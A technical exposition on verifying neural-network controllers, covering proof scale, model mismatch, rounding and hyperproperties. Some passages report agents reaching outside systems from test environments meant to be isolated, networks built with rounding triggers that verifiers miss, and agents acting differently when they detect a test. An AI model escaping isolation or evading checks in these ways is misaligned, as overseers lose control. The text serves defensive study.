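| Cart | 4 | 150, 300, 600 | 20 | 2 to 3 seconds |
| Car | 4 | 250, 500, 1,000 | 50 | 22, 19, 49 minutes |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 96, 192, 384 | 10 | 116, 97, 120 minutes |

The times for the last three systems come from forward analysis, which computes an over-approximation of all the states the system can reach. The machines and methods differ from those used for Aurora and Pensieve, so only large differences in time are meaningful. Eliyahu and colleagues list some somewhat bigger learned systems that they did not verify: a packet classifier with 1,024 neurons, a traffic optimiser with 1,200 and a database optimiser with about 1,500.

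The aircraft took the longest to verify despite having the smallest controllers and the fewest decisions. Quadrupling its neurons from 96 to 384 added only 3% to the running time. It is probably difficult because it has six state variables and equations that multiply them together, which the verifier has to approximate. For such systems, shrinking the network would not help much. Researchers also attempt larger systems, such as the quadrotor with twelve state variables in ARCH-COMP's wider collection, but twelve is still a small number of variables.

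Akinwande and colleagues could analyse fifty of the car's decisions because their tool handles about ten at a time, instead of putting fifty copies of the controller into one query. After each segment, it draws a box around every state the car might be in and starts the next segment from that box. The computation therefore grows roughly with the number of segments instead of exponentially with the whole horizon. But the box makes the analysis less precise because it can include states the car never reaches. For example, if the car is always either far away and fast or near and slow, the box also contains "near and fast". Over many segments, these impossible states can accumulate until the proof fails.

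To reduce this loss, they also work backwards. For the requirement to avoid unsafe states, the tool computes an over-approximation of the states from which the car might become unsafe in the last few steps, and checks that the forward set does not overlap it. For the requirement to reach a goal, the tool computes an under-approximation, a set of states from which the car is certain to reach the goal, and checks that the forward set lies inside it. For the car with the largest controller, checking both requirements took 793 seconds in total, compared with 2,928 for forward analysis alone. For the aircraft, the combined method took about twice as long as forward analysis, and for the cart it was slower still. The combined method helps on some problems, but the underlying growth remains.

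These horizons are also short in real time. Fifty decisions of the car cover ten seconds, and ten decisions of the aircraft cover one second. The starting conditions are narrow too. The car starts inside a square with sides of 0.05, in an area 24 units across, with its heading and speed each fixed to within 0.01. Covering a square with sides of 1 at the same heading and speed would take 400 such runs, or more than five days on one machine at 19 minutes each. An engineer could spread the runs over many machines, but covering more headings and speeds would multiply the number of runs.

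### Whether scale is an engineering problem

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that confidence in learned robot policies appears to be fundamentally limited by the same growth in complexity that made the policies useful. Optimists can reply that verifiers have improved quickly, that certificates remove the dependence on horizon, and that designers can train networks to be easy to verify. The optimists' case is stronger for controllers with a handful of state variables. The first version of whiRL could not have handled either the spacecraft or the car.

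Researchers disagree about whether short proofs exist at all for networks that process language. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick out the largest number in a short list, and tried 102 strategies for proving a lower bound on the models' accuracy.

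The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, which gives an exact result. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ lists, or about 17 million. With eight numbers there are about 280 trillion, too many to check this way. A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network computes its answer, for example that it gives more weight to larger numbers. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more of this understanding, and that a more faithful account of the network gave a tighter bound. A short proof based on a poor account may be valid but guarantee an accuracy too low to be useful.

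This partly supports the optimists, because it suggests that progress in understanding networks would also shorten proofs. But the researchers also found that part of what a trained network does looks like noise, with no pattern that a proof could exploit. A proof therefore has to allow for all the small errors adding up in the same direction. If there are a million errors, each at most ε, the worst case is 1,000,000ε. If they are independent and centred on zero, their sum is typically no more than about 1,000ε. The guarantee can therefore be a thousand times too pessimistic, and the problem gets worse with each layer.

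For this reason, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has proposed replacing proof with heuristic arguments (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*). Such an argument treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them, and produces a best estimate instead of a guarantee. Unlike a valid proof, the estimate can be overturned by a later argument.

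The robot shows what would change. Suppose the forward-only robot stands 0.95 metres from the wall, where its neuron is off, and drifts between 0 and 0.1 metres at each of the next ten steps. A verifier reports that it may hit the wall, because the total drift can reach 1 metre. If the ten drifts are independent and every value is equally likely, the chance of a collision is

0.5¹⁰ / 10! ≈ 3 in 10 billion

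Most engineers would accept that risk, and a worst-case proof cannot represent it. But if the drift comes from a steady slope, the ten values are nearly equal, and a steep slope makes the collision almost certain. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly such connections between the values have been searched for.

An engineer who knows the probabilities could get a sound bound of the same size from an ordinary probabilistic proof. Heuristic arguments are meant for the inside of a large network, where nobody can prove that the parts are independent. Christiano and his co-authors set out the requirements for a general method but did not find one that meets them. Estimates may also be unable to replace proofs everywhere, because an attacker who chooses the inputs will look for the combination that an assumption of independence treats as negligible. Guarding against such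 rare, deliberately chosen inputs was one of the main reasons for wanting proofs.

Dalrymple and colleagues' plan avoids part of this dispute because the verifier would not have to analyse the large AI system that designs the policy. The verifier would still have to handle all the state variables, and a model of a national power grid has far more than six. The plan therefore depends on certificates, or on dividing the grid into parts that engineers can verify separately.

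## Whether the verified model matches the deployed system

More computing power can extend a proof to longer runs, but it can't show that the environment model is right, because a solver works only with the constraints an engineer gives it. Someone has to compare those constraints with the real system and check that the network in the query is the one that will be deployed.

### One missing transition

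Let R(x, x′) be the transitions that the real system can make, and T(x, x′) those that the model allows. Suppose the model over-approximates the system, meaning that every transition in R is also in T and the model's initial states include every real starting state. Then every real run is also a run of the model, so a proof about the model also covers the real system.

If T omits one transition that the real system can make, the proof doesn't cover any run that uses that transition. The system may still be safe. For example, the robot that could reverse would avoid the wall even if the drift were four times the modelled limit, but showing this took a separate calculation.

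An engineer can confirm a twelve-step counterexample by checking that its twelve transitions can happen in the deployed system. To confirm that a proof holds for that system, the engineer has to show that every transition missing from T is impossible, and there are usually infinitely many.

### Aurora and Pensieve on real connections

The whiRL papers contain models at both ends of this trade-off. For Aurora, the congestion controller, Eliyahu and colleagues put almost no limits on how the network can behave. The new measurements at each step can take nearly any values, so packet loss can get worse even after Aurora cuts its sending rate. The model also allows any starting history, because a congestion controller has to handle route changes and new traffic from other users.

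This model omits very little that a real connection could do, so a correct proof based on it should transfer well. Its counterexamples transfer less reliably. In one, Aurora keeps its rate unchanged despite heavy, fluctuating loss, while delay stays within 1% of its minimum. On a real network, such heavy loss with so little delay requires routers that have little room to store waiting packets and so drop them instead of delaying them.

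The fluctuating loss also needs a cause, which could be a change in the available capacity or in Aurora's own sending rate. If Aurora sends a steady 12 megabits per second, a sending ratio of 2 means that 6 megabits per second get through, and a ratio of 4 means that only 3 do. A rise from 2 to 4 would then mean that the capacity available to Aurora had halved, perhaps because someone else started a large download. If Aurora's rate was changing instead, those changes were its earlier decisions, and a one-step query doesn't check whether the neural network would have made them. The counterexample shows a weakness in the neural network's response, but Aurora may never produce the history that leads to it.

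The properties also cover fewer conditions than the model does. If the lowest delay so far is 50 milliseconds, "excellent conditions" means that ten successive average delays stay at or below 50.5 milliseconds. A proof about excellent conditions therefore wouldn't cover a home wireless connection whose average delay varies by 2 milliseconds.

Amir and colleagues made much stronger assumptions in their proof about Pensieve on slow connections. They assumed that all eight download times were equal, at some value between 4 and 15 seconds, and that the buffer was fixed at four seconds of video.

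The assumption about the buffer is more reasonable than it looks. If the buffer holds b seconds of video and the next four-second chunk takes t seconds to arrive, the buffer then holds

max(0, b − t) + 4

If b is 4 and t is at least 4, the result is 4 again, so once the buffer is down to a single chunk, it stays there as long as downloads remain slow. But the proof doesn't cover a viewer who enters a slow spell with 30 seconds in the buffer. If each chunk takes five seconds to download, that buffer loses one second per chunk and still holds 22 seconds after eight chunks.

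Amir and colleagues describe their assumptions as realistic. That seems fair for the range of 4 to 15 seconds, but not for eight identical download times. A 1-megabyte chunk takes five seconds to download at 1.6 megabits per second. If Pensieve then moves to a higher resolution with 2-megabyte chunks, the download time stays the same only if the connection speed doubles at that moment. In practice, equal times require a steady connection and eight chunks of the same size.

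The researchers also tried times only in steps of 0.1 seconds, which leaves out values such as 5.03. They probably needed the steps because throughput is size divided by time, and most verifiers don't accept division by a variable. An over-approximation could cover the missing values. For a chunk of 1 megabyte, the time could vary from 5.0 to 5.1 seconds while the throughput varied separately from 0.196 to 0.2 megabytes per second. This would include every real pair but also some impossible ones, such as the longest time with the highest throughput, and it is unknown whether the proof would still succeed.

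A proof can succeed even with a loosened model. The proof about DeepRM's preference for the second job succeeded even though the model allowed combinations of resource use that no real cluster would reach. But the proof assumed five identical jobs, and a real queue often contains different kinds of jobs.

### Changes to the policy before verification

The deployed policy can differ from the verified one as well. Aurora's original neurons used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. whiRL relies on the verifier Marabou, which doesn't support tanh, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced these neurons with ReLUs and retrained the network. The retrained network earned a similar reward.

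A similar reward is weak evidence of similar behaviour. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned about the same average reward, but the copies failed under different conditions. Some failed only under fluctuating loss, and the failures of others depended on whether the sending ratios exceeded a particular value. If copies with the same design can differ this much, so can a ReLU copy and the tanh original. The simple remedy is to deploy the version that passed verification, which has little downside if that version really performs as well.

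The original Pensieve and DeepRM networks output a probability for each action, and the program draws an action according to those probabilities. The researchers removed this randomness, so the verified versions always take the same action in the same state. This matters for the Pensieve proof because its formula requires only that some other resolution be more probable than the highest one. A random policy could satisfy that formula and still pick the highest resolution 49% of the time. Even a 1% chance per chunk gives a 63% chance of picking it at least once in 100 chunks.

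Removing randomness can also create faults. In the counterexample for fast connections, the deterministic Pensieve always chooses the lowest resolution. If the random version gave the higher resolutions a combined probability of 10%, it would choose the lowest resolution eight times in a row only 43% of the time. Eliyahu and colleagues mention that randomness may stop an imperfect policy from getting stuck, and warn that their results concern variants of the three systems. The published proofs and counterexamples are therefore good evidence about what the tool can do, but weaker evidence about the original systems.

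Even an unchanged network is only one part of a program. Other code turns measurements into the network's inputs and turns its outputs into actions. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the complete calculation as

u(f(e(x)))

where e prepares the inputs, f is the network and u interprets the output. A verifier normally analyses only f, and Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting a property of f to a property of the whole program.

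For example, Pensieve's input code divides times by ten seconds, so a buffer of four seconds reaches the network as 0.4. If an engineer types 4 into the query, the verifier analyses a buffer of 40 seconds and gives no warning. Cordeiro and colleagues know of only one attempt to address this problem in a programming language, the specification language Vehicle, in which the user defines e and u together with the property.

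### Rounding errors

Most verifiers do not model the rounding in a deployed network, whose floating-point numbers keep only a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because the format cannot hold 2²⁴ + 1, while in the 64-bit format it gives 1. The order of operations also affects the result, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x/(|x| + 1), a function some networks use in their neurons. In exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

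That difference would rarely matter, but someone can design a network to make such differences matter a great deal. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, started with a network that recognises handwritten digits. They added neurons whose sums depend on the precision or order of the calculation, and used them to trigger wrong answers. One of their networks classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor with the same weights each time, classified 0.11% correctly when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten.

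Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks, in ten configurations. None detected the trigger based on precision. All of them detected the easiest trigger based on order and missed the hardest, although the hardest never activated in any environment the researchers tried. A verifier can therefore compute correct bounds for the exact network and still miss behavior that occurs in the deployed one.

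The study is limited evidence about DRL policies because it used image classifiers that the researchers built to deceive verifiers, and because it did not test Marabou. The results matter most to a buyer who receives a network and its proof from a supplier they don't trust.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, also studied ordinary networks, testing a program that certifies that no small change to an image can alter its classification. The program has its own formal proof, but the proof assumes that the network uses exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained networks, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. A search using test images found no false certificates at the sizes the program normally certifies, 0.141 to 0.3.

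Murray then tampered with the weights by adding a very large constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. These changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors that can outweigh the network's real signal. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search found that 24 of those certificates were false. On a harder set of images, 7.9% of the certificates were false.

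Murray fixes this kind of certificate by calculating how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones and requiring that much extra margin before certifying an image. The extra margin made little difference on most of the networks in the study. The method covers ReLU networks but not tanh networks, because the computer's version of tanh is itself rounded. It also covers only single decisions, so in a closed loop an engineer would have to allow for the error in T at every step.

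Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 examples of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% of the examples, incorrect verdicts on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. About a fifth of the verdicts were therefore wrong. Software verifiers aren't yet a practical replacement for network verifiers.

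For a small policy from a trusted source, rounding is probably a smaller problem than the environment model, but it still matters when a property depends on an exact value. In the heavy-loss counterexample, Aurora's output is exactly zero, which means "keep the current rate". The deployed network might output -0.00000001 for the same input, which formally counts as a decrease. An engineer can avoid this by requiring a minimum decrease, and should replay any counterexample on the deployed code.

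### A racing car in a hallway

Few studies have put verified policies into a physical machine and counted the failures. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues did this in *Case Study* (2019) with a small racing car that drives through hallways with right-angled turns. The car observes its surroundings with LiDAR, which measures how far laser rays travel before they hit something. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers the car ten times a second.

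The researchers wanted to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall during a seven-second run of about 70 decisions. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide. The verifier, Verisig, divided this strip into pieces and analysed each separately.

A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, and Verisig could handle about 40. Even with 41 rays, an average piece took more than three hours, and two of the 100 pieces didn't finish within a day. The difficulty comes mainly from the environment. With 21 rays, analysing the network took only about a tenth of the total time. If the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray aimed near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities.

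The researchers trained twelve controllers that used 21 rays. Verisig proved seven of them safe. Verification ran out of time on four others and the software crashed on one, so these five were neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe. The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each controller in each of two settings, one with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and one with the hallway left as it was.

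A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. The table totals the results in two ways, by whether the controller had a proof and by which training algorithm (TD3 or DDPG) produced it.

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 7 with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| 5 without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| 6 trained with TD3 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
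| 6 trained with DDPG | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |

The seven verified controllers had six crashes even with reflective surfaces covered, so the model did not include everything the car could do. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to LiDAR faults that they couldn't completely eliminate. When a ray strikes a reflective surface, it may bounce away, and the sensor then reports no obstacle in that direction, even if a wall is one metre away. The environment model did not include such readings, so the proofs didn't cover them.

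These faults were much more common in the unchanged hallway. Of two verified controllers trained with DDPG, one completed none of its ten runs and the other completed two of ten. The four DDPG controllers without a proof completed 20 of 40. Results in this setting differed almost entirely by training algorithm, and having a proof made no visible difference.

Ivanov and colleagues write that verification is strongly correlated with safe performance in the covered hallway. The verified controllers did perform well there, but so did the others, at 91% and 90%. The results therefore show that the model was fairly accurate without reflections, but not that a proof helped to identify the safer controllers.

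The difficulty of verifying a controller may have been more informative about its later performance than the verdict was. Verisig had to divide the starting strip into 0.2-centimetre pieces for the two DDPG controllers that later failed. Pieces of 0.5 centimetres were enough for the five verified TD3 controllers, which each completed nine of ten runs in the unchanged hallway. The researchers suggest that a controller that needs smaller pieces may be more sensitive to small changes in its inputs. This is plausible, but the sample of seven controllers is too small to separate the effect of sensitivity from that of the training algorithm.

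The missing fault would be easy to describe in the model, but verifying the model would then take a lot of computation. If each of the 21 rays may either work or report open space, there are 2²¹, or about two million, combinations at every decision. Limiting the fault to exactly five rays still leaves 20,349. When the researchers simulated the fault by removing five rays around the turn, the controllers that had crashed most in the real hallway again did worst. The four controllers they simulated stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs, so a verifier with this fault in its model should find real counterexamples for all four. The researchers tried and failed to train a controller that could cope with missing rays.

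The equations also left out the car's sideways slip, because most verifiers couldn't handle the function that describes it, and used measured constants without any margin for error. Strictly speaking, the real car therefore probably made transitions outside T at almost every step. These errors seem to have mattered much less than the reflections. Leaving out a single kind of event can make a model's guarantee worthless, even when small errors throughout the model don't.

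Conventional software has similar problems where a verified part meets the rest of the system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs. Most occurred where verified code met unverified code or relied on a false assumption about it. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered, so the proofs were effective there and narrowed the search for remaining faults.

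### Testing the assumptions

An engineer can look for missing transitions before relying on a proof. In a conformance test, the engineer records runs of the real system and checks that T allows every recorded transition. For the robot, this means calculating the drift after each step,

w = d − v − d′

and checking that it lies between 0 and 0.1 metres. For the car, the engineer could compare each LiDAR reading with the distance that a map of the hallway predicts. Such a test would have exposed the reflections before anyone spent days on verification.

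A single recorded violation shows that the model is incomplete. Successful checks can never prove the opposite, but under some assumptions they do limit the probability of an error. Suppose 300 independent measurements of the robot's drift, taken in the conditions in which it will work, all stay within 0.1 metres. If the true chance of exceeding 0.1 metres were 1% per step, the probability of 300 clean measurements in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance is below 1% per step.

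If the model has a 1% chance of error at each step, the probability that it holds for all twelve steps is 0.99¹², or about 89%. Raising this to 99% with the same confidence takes about 3,600 measurements that all agree with the model. The calculation fails if conditions change, for example if the robot was measured only on dry floors and later works on a wet one.

The same reasoning applies when software learns the environment model from data. The engineer can let T include every next state within some margin of the learned prediction, and set the margin to the largest error in 300 new measurements. If the next measurement comes from the same conditions, the chance that its error exceeds the margin is at most 1 in 301. A wider margin makes the model more trustworthy but the proof harder to complete.

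Because conditions change, some researchers keep checking a proof's assumptions after deployment. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) start with a logical formula that states which assumptions are together enough for the proof to apply. They build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it currently holds, then combine the estimates according to the formula.

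Suppose a proof requires both that the floor is dry and that the sensor is working, and monitors estimate the probabilities of these conditions at 90% and 80%. If the conditions are independent, the probability that both hold is 72%. If nothing is known about how they are related, it could be as low as 70%. Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on the error in their combined estimates. In two case studies, the combined monitor was better calibrated than the separate ones (its probabilities matched actual frequencies more closely), and it predicted safety violations.

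A warning helps only if something can still prevent the accident. Suppose the robot's drift rises from 0.1 to 0.2 metres. In the worst run, a monitor detects this after one step, when the robot is 1.3 metres from the wall. If the robot can only move forward, the best it can do is stand still, and the drift then carries it into the wall at step eight instead of step seven. A robot that can reverse would have plenty of time to avoid the wall. The car moves at up to about 2.4 metres per second, or 24 centimetres between decisions, so it would need a fallback that works almost immediately. A designer who relies on monitoring must therefore also build a fallback and prove or test it separately.

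### Agents in isolated test environments

Developers often test language-model agents in environments meant to be isolated, where an agent can run programs but can't reach outside systems. Assuming that this isolation holds simplifies proofs about the agent. T then contains no transition in which the agent's action affects anything outside the environment, so the model can omit the outside world.

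In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached real outside systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. If a proof had assumed isolation, its model would have been missing the transitions for those connections. The proof would still have been mathematically valid, but it wouldn't have covered anything the agents did outside the environment.

Leaving part of the environment out of the model is harder to correct than a wrong bound on drift. If a robot drifts twice as far as expected, the engineer changes one number and reruns the query. If an agent turns out to have internet access, the engineer has to add the internet to the model, and nobody knows how to describe it precisely enough for a useful proof.

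Any guarantee that depends on isolation therefore needs separate evidence that the environment is isolated. Independent testers can look for connections to the outside, and a monitor outside the agent's control can stop a run when it detects unexpected traffic. Verified software such as the seL4 kernel could provide part of the evidence. The study by Fonseca and colleagues suggests testers should concentrate on where verified software meets unverified code and settings.

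## Which safety properties can be stated over sequences of states

Even with an accurate environment model and a fast solver, a proof requires someone to write the safety requirement as a formula. "The robot never touches the wall" was easy to write because it depends only on the distance d, which the model contains. People also worry that learned agents will leak secrets, lie or pursue hidden aims. Some of these concerns can be seen in a single run of the system, others only by comparing several runs, and a few have no agreed definition.

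### Judging one run at a time

A run, or trace, is the sequence of states a system passes through. A trace property is a set of allowed runs, and a system satisfies it if every run the system can produce is in the set. Whether a run is allowed does not depend on the other runs.

Safety and liveness properties are both trace properties, defined in terms of the finite beginnings of runs. In a safety property, every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into an allowed run. If the robot must never touch the wall, for example, a run violates the property once the robot has touched it, whatever happens next. In a liveness property, every finite beginning can be continued into an allowed run. If the robot must eventually come within 1.5 metres of the wall, it can still do so no matter how long it has stayed farther away.

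Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose an agent must obtain permission at some point, and must not delete any file before then. The ban on early deletion is a safety property, and the demand that permission eventually arrives is a liveness property. The same split works for any trace property P, because a run can violate P in only two ways. Either it reaches a point beyond repair, or it stays repairable forever and never gets repaired. Let S exclude the runs that reach a point beyond repair, and let L exclude the other violations. Then

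P = S ∩ L

The safety and liveness parts need different evidence. A finite run can refute a safety property, so bounded model checking suits these properties well. Refuting a liveness property requires an infinite run that never reaches a good state. Eliyahu and colleagues search for a loop that contains no good state, but they point out that a violating run need not contain a loop. A safety proof usually relies on an invariant, while a liveness proof relies on a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever, such as the spacecraft's certificate, whose value fell by at least a minimum amount at every step until docking.

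A deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety requirement. "The robot comes within 1.5 metres of the wall in at most three steps" fails as soon as three steps have passed without success. Eliyahu and colleagues used requirements of this kind for Pensieve, the video streamer, because its count of remaining chunks falls at every step and so no state can recur. They call this "bounded liveness" and class it as neither safety nor liveness, because they define a safety violation as a visit to a single bad state. Under the general definition, it is a safety property whose bad event is a sequence of states. Designers usually want the deadline, since a guarantee that a blurred video will eventually sharpen is of little use to viewers without a time limit.

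### Comparing runs

A trace property cannot rule out information leaks without also rejecting some harmless programs. Suppose a program reads one secret bit and then publishes one bit, and write each run as (secret, published). A program that always publishes 0 has the runs (0, 0) and (1, 0), and one that always publishes 1 has the runs (0, 1) and (1, 1). Neither leaks anything. A trace property that accepts both programs must allow all four runs, so it also accepts a program with the runs (0, 0) and (1, 1), which publishes the secret every time.

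*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements that go beyond trace properties. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so it accepts or rejects a system's whole collection of runs at once. The standard example is non-interference, which requires that the actions of someone with access to secrets have no effect on what an outsider observes. Another example, from service-level agreements, is a limit on the average response time across all runs. This is a hyperproperty because one slow run does not violate it. The paper also proves a counterpart of the earlier theorem, in which every hyperproperty is the intersection of a safety hyperproperty and a liveness hyperproperty.

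Network verifiers can check some hyperproperties with a trick that multi-step queries already use. For a deterministic network N with a public input p and a secret input h, the query is

∃ p, h, h′ : N(p, h) ≠ N(p, h′)

If the solver returns UNSAT, the secret never affects the output. The solver needs a copy of the network for each decision in each run, so comparing two runs of four decisions takes eight copies, as many as an ordinary query over eight decisions. The first version of whiRL handled at most eight decisions for Aurora, the congestion controller, under heavy packet loss.

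Over-approximation is also less reliable for hyperproperties than for trace properties. If a trace property is proved for a model that allows every run of the real system and possibly others, it holds for the real system too. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* warns that this reasoning can fail for hyperproperties, since removing runs can make a secure system insecure.

For example, suppose the requirement is only that an outsider who sees the published bit cannot rule out either value of the secret bit. A model in which the program may publish either bit, whatever the secret, meets this requirement. The real program might always publish the secret, which leaks it completely even though all the program's runs are in the model. An engineer can avoid this problem by requiring instead that any two runs with the same public input publish the same bit. The model fails this stricter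 requirement, so the engineer gets a counterexample. If a model meets the stricter requirement, so does every system whose runs are all in that model.

### Sorting the concerns about agents

These definitions make it possible to sort common worries about agents by the kind of formula they need.

| Concern | Kind of property | What the model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| A robot hits a wall | Safety | The distance and everything that can change it |
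| An agent deletes files without permission | Safety | A record of permissions and every way to delete a file |
| An agent never finishes its task | Liveness, or safety with a deadline | A test for "finished" |
| An agent leaks a password | Hyperproperty | Every channel that outsiders can observe |
| An agent behaves differently when it detects a test | Hyperproperty | Pairs of situations that differ only in signs of a test |
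| An agent deceives or manipulates someone | Unclear until someone defines it | Depends on the definition |

A property with a simple formula can still be hard to prove. "Never delete a file without permission" is as short as "never touch the wall", but an agent can also delete a file by running a program that deletes it, so the model of the environment has to cover what programs do. "Never cause harm elsewhere in the world" is also simple to state, but the model usually has no variable that represents such harm.

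The password example is difficult for a different reason, which is that the designer must specify which facts may flow to whom. An email assistant that answers "Are you free on Tuesday?" has to let a private calendar influence a message to an outsider, and strict non-interference would forbid this. The proof also covers only the channels in the model. If the model includes the text of each message but not its timing, an agent could reveal a secret through its delays without violating the formula.

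Stating a property about deception takes more preparation. A common philosophical account defines deception as intentionally causing someone to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formalized this account in 2023 using causal models of games. Suppose a sales agent tells a customer that two seats are left on a flight when there are fifty. To apply such a definition to this case, an engineer needs at least three things that the robot's model did not contain.

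To define deception, the engineer needs to represent the customer's belief and how messages change it. The engineer also needs to represent the agent's own belief, which Ward and colleagues infer from how the agent would act if it observed that the statement was true or false. Finally, the engineer needs a test of intent. Roughly, the agent intends the customer's false belief if another course of action would have served the agent just as well had the customer been certain to form that belief anyway.

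This test depends on the agent's objective, but the multi-step queries include the trained network without the reward used to train it. Intent in this sense is not a property of the runs alone, because two identical networks have identical runs but could get different verdicts if people attribute different objectives to them. If the engineer fixes the objective and adds the alternative courses of action to the model, the test compares runs, which makes it a hyperproperty.

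Manipulation could be defined similarly, for example as causing a person to make a choice they would not have made with accurate information. This definition also requires comparing two runs, and it needs a model of how the person chooses, which nobody knows how to build precisely enough.

A designer might settle instead for a trace property requiring that the agent never state a seat count that differs from the one in the database. An engineer could model this and perhaps prove it. The rule also forbids honest mistakes, which is probably welcome, but it allows the agent to say "people are booking fast" even if nobody has booked for a week. A proof of the rule would be useful to customers, but it would not show that the agent never deceives them.

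### What Aurora's endless guarantee requires

Even an ordinary trace property can guarantee much less than its description suggests. Amir and colleagues report a proof that, for "any infinite run" in excellent network conditions, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. Eliyahu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this proof, had reported a counterexample to what appears to be the same requirement. The formula is still worth examining, assuming the proof is right.

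Each of the ten sets of measurements in Aurora's state contains a latency gradient (whether delay is rising or falling), a latency ratio (delay compared with the lowest so far) and a sending ratio. Let E be the set of states in which all ten gradients lie between −ε and ε, all ten latency ratios lie between 1 and 1 + ε, and all ten sending ratios equal exactly 1. With N(x) as the network's output, where a positive number means "raise the rate", the formula for a state that is not good is

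¬G(x) = (x ∈ E) ∧ (N(x) ≤ 0)

Every state outside E therefore counts as good, whatever the network does there.

Suppose Aurora sends 1,000 packets in one interval and 999 arrive. The sending ratio is 1000/999, or about 1.001, and the state leaves E. That measurement stays in the history for ten decisions, so the state stays outside E for all ten. One lost packet in every tenth interval, or one in 10,000, therefore keeps the state outside E forever. The network could then lower its rate at every decision and the run would still satisfy the property, because states outside E count as good by definition.

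For infinite runs, the property is that if conditions become excellent and stay excellent forever, Aurora raises its rate again and again. Conditions on a real link are unlikely to stay excellent if the controller does its job, because repeatedly raising the rate eventually fills the link, and then delay grows or packets are lost.

The proof at k = 2 would establish a more practical property: after ten clean intervals, at least one of every two successive decisions is an increase, for as long as the measurements stay clean. But the formula doesn't include the size of the changes. According to *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026), Aurora multiplies the rate by 1 + αa if its output a is zero or positive, and divides the rate by 1 − αa if a is negative, where α is a constant.

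Suppose α is 0.1 and the outputs alternate between 0.01 and −1. Over two decisions, the rate changes by a factor of

1.001 / 1.1 = 0.91

After sixteen decisions, the rate is below half its starting value, even though every second decision increased it. The property holds throughout, yet the user's download keeps slowing down on a perfect connection.

As a partial remedy, Amir and colleagues' tool can also search for a limit on how much the network ever lowers its rate in one decision under excellent conditions. A designer who also knew the minimum size of the increases could calculate whether the rate must grow. The designer could instead require a minimum rate directly, but would have to add the rate to the model, because Aurora's inputs are ratios and gradients and do not include it.

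The designer could also widen E, for instance by allowing sending ratios up to 1.01. The theorem would then cover connections that occasionally lose a packet, but it would be harder to prove and might be false.

### Whether one decision is enough

A longer horizon would not have fixed Aurora's property, because the weakness lies in the set E. Zangooei and colleagues focus on that part of the problem. They prefer properties of a single decision that hold over a range of inputs. They argue that if the policy decides acceptably for every input in the range, the proof covers every run that could lead to one of those inputs, and nobody has to model how the system reached it.

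Their tool, diffRL, checks properties of the form

for all x in X and all permitted s: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

A robustness property requires that small changes to any of the inputs never change the action by more than a set tolerance. A monotonicity property requires the action to move in the expected direction when one input rises. For example, a faster connection should not lead to a lower video resolution. The published general formula for an increasing policy puts the two actions in the wrong order, but the pairs of resolutions that diffRL checks match the intended meaning. Both kinds of property compare two runs of the same policy, each one decision long, so diffRL uses two copies of the network.

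The diffRL evaluation covered Pensieve, a version of Aurora with only nine inputs, and CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of users on a mobile network. For agents that choose from a list of actions, diffRL sends the solver a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six resolutions, and a change of three or more levels counts as a violation, which gives six queries for each monotonicity property and twelve for robustness. If a query did not finish within ten minutes, its result counted as unknown.

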